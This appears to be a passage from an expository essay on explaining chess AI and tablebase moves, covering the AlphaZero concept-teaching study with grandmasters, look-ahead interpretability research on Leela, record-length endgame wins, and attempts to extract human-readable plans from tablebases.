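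| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The changes in the last column come from the scores. Schut and colleagues print 6% for the fourth player, which would be correct for a score of seven out of sixteen.

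All four players improved, but the first player accounts for five of the eleven additional solutions. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

The players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept is one observation, the smallest standard error consistent with these results is about 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The gain probably isn't just luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published error implies.

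The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one described a solution as a very nice idea that is hard to spot. They also found the puzzles very complicated and some of the moves unnatural.

### What the players may have learned

Schut and colleagues mention no control group. They acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. A player who has just seen AlphaZero reject the natural move in twelve puzzles could learn to distrust natural moves, and so score better in the third phase without learning any particular concept. The researchers think players of this strength are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the first player's score of zero was low enough to allow for such an effect.

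The researchers also trained the student network on random positions as a control, but they had no similar control for the grandmasters. They could have added one without recruiting a fifth player. Each grandmaster had studied different concepts, so the researchers could have tested each of them on some of the others' puzzles as well. If scores had risen equally on concepts a player had never studied, the gain would have come from general practice or priming. The extra puzzles would have meant more work for players who were already spending a long time on each one.

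Another check would be to mix in positions where the natural move is best. This would distinguish players who understood when to regroup from those who had only learned to expect surprising moves, because the latter would retreat the queen even when the attack worked and taking on h5 was best.

Scoring players by their agreement with AlphaZero could also deny them credit for equally good moves, if engines disagree about some of these puzzles as they did about Deep Blue's thirty-sixth move. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles, so anyone can analyse them with another engine, but they can't share AlphaZero or the players' individual answers, so nobody outside the team can rescore the study.

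A correct move also doesn't show that the player chose it for the right reason. The player's written thoughts could show the reason, and the comment on 21.Qd2 suggests that the player understood that position, but the player had already seen the solution. A better test would be the reasons given for correct moves in the third phase, before seeing AlphaZero's line. On this concept, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

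The study shows that words may not be necessary for teaching a chess concept. If some of the gain came from the concepts, the grandmasters learned something useful from about a dozen examples, even though its discoverers could barely describe it. Players have always learned partly from examples. But when examples are used to explain a move, a reader can't check the explanation against the board, because it contains no claim about the position that could be false.

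### Looking ahead inside Leela

A concept vector shows that some pattern in the network correlates with AlphaZero's preferred lines. The two filters don't test whether changing the pattern would change the move. Researchers have run that kind of test for tactical moves on Leela, which has a similar design to AlphaZero and a public network.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela's network, run without Leela's search, had learned to look ahead on its own. The network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. It isn't programmed to try out moves, yet it plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

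In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook mates on h4. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the mate, it should somehow represent the rook's move to h4 before the knight has moved. This network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could look for that representation in the activations for h4.

The researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, in which it gave the sacrifice a low probability. Then they copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the sacrifice much less probable, the original activations for that square must have held information that the choice depended on.

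Across the puzzles, copying the square of the player's next move (h4 in this case) in the tenth layer had an average effect large enough to lower the correct move's probability from, say, 50% to 13%. The researchers also copied each of the other squares, except the one where the first move lands and the one that differed between the positions. The most influential of these would have lowered the same 50% only to about 37%.

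A small separate program, called a probe, could also predict the player's second move in the line from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time. Jenner and colleagues describe this as predicting the best move two turns ahead. The move is the third ply, after the player's first move and the opponent's reply.

This result depends heavily on the choice of puzzles. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left 22,500. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, as in Morphy's queen sacrifice on b8. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

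In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. He found traces of the player's moves at the fifth and seventh plies, though a probe's accuracy fell with distance and was quite low by the seventh. The effects varied with the pattern of captures, and one part of the network responded most strongly in puzzles that end in mate.

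Cruz also chose 609 puzzles in which the network gave about equal probability to two first moves. Interfering with the square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network's choice therefore seems to depend on the consequences of both moves, which is roughly the kind of comparison a contrastive explanation describes. Cruz warns that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

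### A quiet move with no positional reason

Leela's network sometimes finds a forcing solution in a middle layer but then plays a quiet move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was wrong. More than three-quarters of the correct moves were checks, a similar share were captures, and nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. The network's final choice was a quiet move 68.3% of the time.

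The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still worked in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a strong bias towards safe play in the last layers overrode it. When they adjusted the activations to counter this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The network chose each of those quiet moves because of a general leaning towards safety, in a position where it had already found a better move. A commentator working from the board could say that the move protects the king and improves a piece, and both statements might be true, but they wouldn't explain why the network chose it. An accurate explanation would give no reason to copy the move.

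This applies only to the network without search. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, its estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose, so Leela's search would probably correct many of these errors. Sandmann and colleagues looked only at puzzles with a clear solution, so their results give no reason to think that the network's quiet moves are usually mistakes.

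### What is known about quiet moves

For long-term positional moves, researchers have mostly looked for features of the current position. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human concepts can be read quite accurately from AlphaZero's network, although the program never saw a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked in another strong network for features such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where enemy pawns can't drive a knight away. They identified these features with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

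Accuracy falls in the deeper layers, which are closest to the choice of a move, so that choice may be hard to explain with familiar motifs. The network may combine the features into something that has no name, or keep them in a form that a simple probe can't read. In either case, finding a feature in the activations doesn't show that it influenced a particular move.

Schut and colleagues come closer, because their concepts concern whole sequences of moves and some of their examples involve quiet moves. But none of this work has located a specific future move in the network and shown that the choice of a quiet move depended on it, as Jenner and colleagues did for the knight sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues' method needs one best line so that researchers know which square to examine, but after a quiet move the player's next move often depends on the opponent's reply.

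A piece's destination might be easier to test than its next move. If White's queen heads for c4 in most lines after 37.Qc1, an experimenter could check whether Leela also gives the move a high probability, then interfere with the activations for c4. A large drop in the probability of 37.Qc1 would suggest that Leela chooses the retreat to bring the queen to c4. "The queen is heading for c4" would then be a faithful explanation of the choice, though a player would still need to know what the queen does there.

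## Endgame wins that last hundreds of moves

A tablebase is a database that gives the proven result and the best moves for every chess position with a small number of pieces. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Their moves are proven to be best, whereas a reader can doubt AlphaZero's queen retreat because the case for it depends on one program's calculations. Some tablebase wins take more than 500 moves, and people understand very little of how those wins work.

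### Working backwards from checkmate

A program that builds a tablebase starts from the checkmates and works backwards, a method called retrograde analysis, whereas an engine searches forwards. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, explains that the program can compute the exact minimax value of each position because it covers every position with the given pieces.

These entries belong to the table for king and queen against king.

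| Plies to mate | White | Black's king | To move | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | King c6, queen b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 0 | King c6, queen d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | King c6, queen g7 | b8 | White | The queen mates on b7 |
| 1 | King c6, queen g7 | d8 | White | The queen mates on d7 |
| 2 | King c6, queen g7 | c8 | Black | Both legal moves, to b8 and d8, allow mate |
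| 3 | King c5, queen g7 | c8 | White | The king moves to c6 |

The program marks a position with White to move as a win if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black, and White chooses the quickest winning move. It marks a position with Black to move as lost only if every legal move leads to a win for White, and Black chooses the move that delays the loss longest. The program repeats these steps until it finds no new wins, and the remaining positions are draws. The result contains the same kind of proof as the solution trees in the section on Morphy's game, but for all positions at once.

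The length of a win can be counted in several ways. *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013) gives three figures for a position with White's king on a3, White's pawn on g2 and Black's king on a5, with Black to move. White needs 10 moves to make the first pawn move, 19 to promote the pawn and 28 to give mate. The 28 moves are the distance to mate, and the 19 are the distance to conversion, which counts the moves until a capture, a promotion or mate. The 10 moves matter because either player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

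The move a table ranks first can depend on whether it counts moves to conversion or to mate. For example, White's queen might be able to either take a rook and mate on the third move or ignore the rook and mate on the second. Counting to conversion puts the capture first and counting to mate puts the quicker mate first, though a player would be happy with either.

### A mate in 549 moves

The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, and Haworth prints all 1,097 plies. White begins with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. On move 6 the pawn reaches g8 and becomes a knight instead of a queen. This surprising move works because Black's bishop is attacking White's queen on h8, and the new knight gives check, which Black must answer instead of taking the queen. A new queen on g8 would not give check, and after 6...Bxh8 7.Qxh8 White would have only a queen against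 a rook and a knight.

The next capture comes on move 509, when White's queen takes the rook. For the 502 moves between the two captures, White has a queen and a knight against Black's rook, bishop and knight. In a real game, Black could have claimed a draw long before move 509. The position after Black's sixty-eighth move, with White to play, is as follows.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | h7 | d3 |
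| Queen | g5 | none |
| Rook | none | f1 |
| Bishop | none | d4 |
| Knight | h6 | e3 |

The next ten moves by each side go like this.

| Moves | Play | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 69–71 | Qb5+ Kc3, Qa5+ Kd3, Qg5 Rf6 | White's queen gives two checks and returns to g5, and Black's rook moves |
| 72–74 | Qb5+ Ke4, Qb7+ Kd3, Qd7 Kc3 | The queen gives two more checks and stops on d7 |
| 75–78 | Qe8 Kd2, Qb5 Kc2, Qe2+ Kc3, Qh5 Rf1 | Black's rook returns to f1 |

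At the end, White's queen is on h5 instead of g5 and Black's king is on c3 instead of d3. Every other piece is back where it was.

The first three moves do have a recognisable purpose. After 71.Qg5 the position is the same as in the diagram table, except that Black has to move. White can't pass, so the queen uses two checks to give Black the move, which suggests that having to move is a disadvantage for Black. The distances to mate support this, since mate is 481 moves away with White to move and 478 with Black to move. But a player who understands this still doesn't know why having to move hurts Black, or how moving the rook to f6 helps White win it 438 moves later.

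A tablebase also gives an exact reason for rejecting another move. If a different queen move at move 69 led to mate in 484 moves, the reason would be that it takes three moves longer. This explanation is true, and it is faithful because the table ranks moves by nothing else, but it gives the player no idea to use in the next position. In Réti's study of 1921, a reader could see on the board where White's two missing moves came from, but here a person can't point to anything that accounts for the three extra moves.

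Many moves in these lines may have no explanation beyond the count. Haworth surveyed both sides' moves in his collection of record wins. About 71% were the single best move by the chosen count, but not the only move that kept the result. Another 14% tied with other moves. Only the remaining 15% or so were forced in some stronger sense, for example because every other move gave up the win.

So a player who wanted to win, however slowly, could often choose a move other than the fastest. Some slower wins may be easier to explain, and the fastest line would not reveal them. For the queen and knight this is only a possibility, since nobody seems to have described such a win. Haworth calls the record lines "the greatest challenge to explain in chess terms".

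### Records with six, seven and eight pieces

Other sources give the seven-piece record as 517 moves for the same ending. *Eight-piece tablebases*, a progress report on Chess.com, explains that one position without pawns takes 517 moves to conversion and 545 to mate. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* confirms 1,034 plies (517 moves) to a winning capture, using a separately generated set of tables. The 549-move mate starts a few moves earlier, with a pawn still on the board. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who helped find the 517-move win, says he prefers to count to conversion because opening captures or promotions can inflate a mate record without adding difficulty.

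The longest win with six pieces is a rook and a knight against two knights, which takes 243 moves to conversion and 262 to mate, according to Haworth.

The longest eight-piece win reported so far takes 584 moves to conversion, 67 more than the seven-piece record by the same count. The position has a pair of blocked pawns on h2 and h3, although ChessBase presents it among Bourzutschky's results for endings without pawns. *Eight-piece tablebases* gives a provisional maximum of 400 for endings with no pawns.

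These wins are shorter than expected. Haworth noticed that the longest mate gets about ten times longer with every three pieces added, and he gave a 90% chance that some eight-piece mate would take at least 1,000 moves. His forecast could still come true, because it is about the number of moves to mate and nobody has finished the eight-piece tables. Lichess' *Op1* describes a public set of tables that covers many practical eight-piece positions but far from all of them.

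### Two bishops against a knight

A much shorter win is a clearer example of what people can learn from a table. In the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, players believed for more than a century that the defender could often hold a draw. They based this on a set-up that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. The knight stands one square diagonally in from a corner, on b2, b7, g2 or g7, with its king beside it.

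In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the table for this ending and found that the bishops generally win, even against that set-up. White may need up to 66 moves to capture the knight, so some defenders can still draw under the fifty-move rule. In one of the longest wins, given by Haworth, White has the king on a8 and bishops on h1 and h6, and Black, to move, has the king on e4 and the knight on g2. The knight is already on one of the four squares, and Black's king can step to f3 to protect it.

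The old belief had the form of a good explanation, because it was short and a player could recognise the position it described and act on it. But it was false, and analysts could not discover this by following lines by hand.

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher in Glasgow, used the ending to test whether an expert could learn from a complete table of solved positions. John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, studied the ending, and the researchers later tested his play. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that he could not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". Roycroft also divided a sample win into five phases and described in *EG* how to win.

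This was a success, but most players would presumably learn less than Roycroft, who was probably the best possible student. Michie and Hayes-Michie call him the world's foremost endgame scholar, and he had spent a long time working with the table.

The researchers then tried a harder ending, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases or otherwise describe its main features. They also invited the grandmasters to suggest principles and name any patterns they noticed. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private.

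Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the grandmasters. They may be right, but strong players also ignore letters because they are busy. The three who replied and wanted no publicity give better evidence that the task was hard, since a grandmaster who had found a clear plan would have had little reason to hide it.

The grandmaster John Nunn took the work further in the 1990s with three books based on tablebases, including *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994), which covers endings such as this one. Haworth writes that Nunn has done as much as anyone to turn the raw data into higher-level information. For example, Nunn gives a move an exclamation mark if it is the only one that keeps the result, or the only one that doesn't waste time. Readers can then see where precision matters and not worry about small differences in speed between moves.

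Nunn therefore went further than Roycroft in organising the data for readers. Haworth's praise doesn't establish whether readers can win with the rules, though. Testing that would require players who had studied the rules to try to win from new positions against the table's best defence.

### Mate with bishop and knight

A king, bishop and knight can force mate against a lone king in at most 33 moves (65 plies). That is far more than players calculate, but the method is in ordinary textbooks and club players learn it.

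Players learn the bishop and knight mate in stages. White first uses all three pieces to push Black's king to the edge of the board. Mate can be forced only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so if the king runs to the wrong corner, White drives it along the edge to the right one before mating. Philidor published a method for driving the king between corners in 1777.

A perfect tablebase line roughly follows these goals. One of Haworth's seven-piece records reaches this ending after 319 moves, with White's king on b6, bishop on c4 and knight on e5 against a lone king on e7. Mate is 27 moves away. Haworth's notation has no comments on this part, but a teacher could describe it as follows.

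| White's moves | What White achieves | Black's king |
|---|---|---|
| 320–329 | The king walks from b6 to e5 and takes over the centre | Goes from f6 to the edge at h4 |
| 330–336 | The pieces drive the king off the h-file | Reaches e1 by way of g3 and f2 |
| 337–341 | The king and bishop keep it near h1, a corner of the bishop's colour | Moves between e1, f1 and g1 |
| 342–346 | The knight takes away g1 and the bishop mates on f3 | Ends on h1 |

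The fit isn't perfect, because Black's king leaves the edge for two moves in the second stage. A player following the textbook might also take longer than 27 moves. Neither point matters much, because the player can see from the board whether each stage worked, without knowing the distance to mate.

A teacher can also explain more easily why another move is worse. If a careless knight move lets the defending king back into the centre, the teacher can say so, and the student will understand why the move is bad. The tablebase might show only that the win takes nine moves longer, which is correct but explains less.

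The ending of two knights against a pawn shows even more clearly that the number of moves can't be the main obstacle. Two knights can't force mate against a lone king, because the king is stalemated just before the end. If Black has a pawn, White can block it with one knight and use the other knight and the king to drive Black's king into a corner. The blocking knight then joins the attack, which frees the pawn to move, so Black isn't stalemated and White has time to mate.

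Winning with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves. The Russian analyst Alexei Troitsky still worked out much of this endgame by hand, and the French champion André Chéron extended his analysis. ChessBase notes that tablebases confirmed much of their work. Before computer analysis, however, nobody had found the 66-move win with two bishops against a knight.

The difference seems to be the intermediate goals. A blocked pawn and a king in a corner are easy to see, and each makes the next stage possible. Players look only a few moves ahead, so they need a goal they can reach by calculation and recognise when they get there. In the 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, thirteen grandmasters produced no such goals that they were willing to publish. In the 549-move mate, ten moves by each side can leave the board almost unchanged, and White's next visible gain may be hundreds of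 moves away.

The longest wins may still have goals that people could find. Players believed in the wrong result for two bishops against a knight until the ending was computed in a table, which Roycroft and Nunn then studied. A queen and a knight against three pieces is a rarer ending, the fifty-move rule removes most of the practical reward for learning it, and few people have tried.

### Programs that look for goals

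Early programmers divided the elementary mates into stages themselves and defined what made one position better than another within each stage. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted a program to find such concepts in the raw table and then teach them to people, especially for problems so complex that people had no useful concepts for them yet.

Researchers started with the much easier problem of what makes a position illegal. A white king, a white rook and a black king can be placed in 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways, and about a third of these are illegal when White is to move, for example because the kings are next to each other. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a session in which a program called CIGOL tried to learn what makes them illegal.

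1. The user entered an illegal position with White's king on c4, the rook on h1 and Black's king on d5.
2. The user entered a second, with the kings on c5 and d6.
3. CIGOL suggested that every position with the rook on h1, White's king on the c-file and Black's king on the d-file was illegal. The user rejected this.
4. CIGOL then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and asked for a name. The user called it "adjacent".

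The program had found a useful idea that nobody had given it, and the person recognised and named it. Schut and colleagues later had the same task with concepts from AlphaZero, but these were too complex for anyone to name easily. Whether two kings are adjacent can be checked from a single position, but a plan for the two bishops would also need to specify what to aim for next. In 1988, the programs were still working out which positions were legal.

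Later researchers have compressed tables in other games. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) describes a tablebase for a Chinese board game with animal pieces, covering positions with up to four pieces. Features of those positions were used to build a decision tree, which takes up less space than the table and evaluates a position through a series of questions. A person could in principle follow the questions, though a tree can be small for a computer and still far too large to remember. Knowing that a position is won also doesn't give a player a plan for winning it.

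*Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) defines a winning strategy for a set of positions as one that always ends in checkmate if White follows it, whatever Black does. A computer can check exactly whether a plan is complete in this sense by working backwards, as it does when building a table. The table itself, with one move listed for every position, would pass as a strategy, but the paper notes that it gives no understandable argument for why it works.

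A page of rules could pass the same check and be readable. The rules wouldn't have to find the fastest win, so they could ignore most of the distinctions in a tablebase. A programmer could start by turning Roycroft's five phases into rules, then have a computer play White by those rules from every won position and list the positions where the knight escapes. A short list would mean that the phases explain most of the win, and each position on it would show an analyst where a rule is missing.
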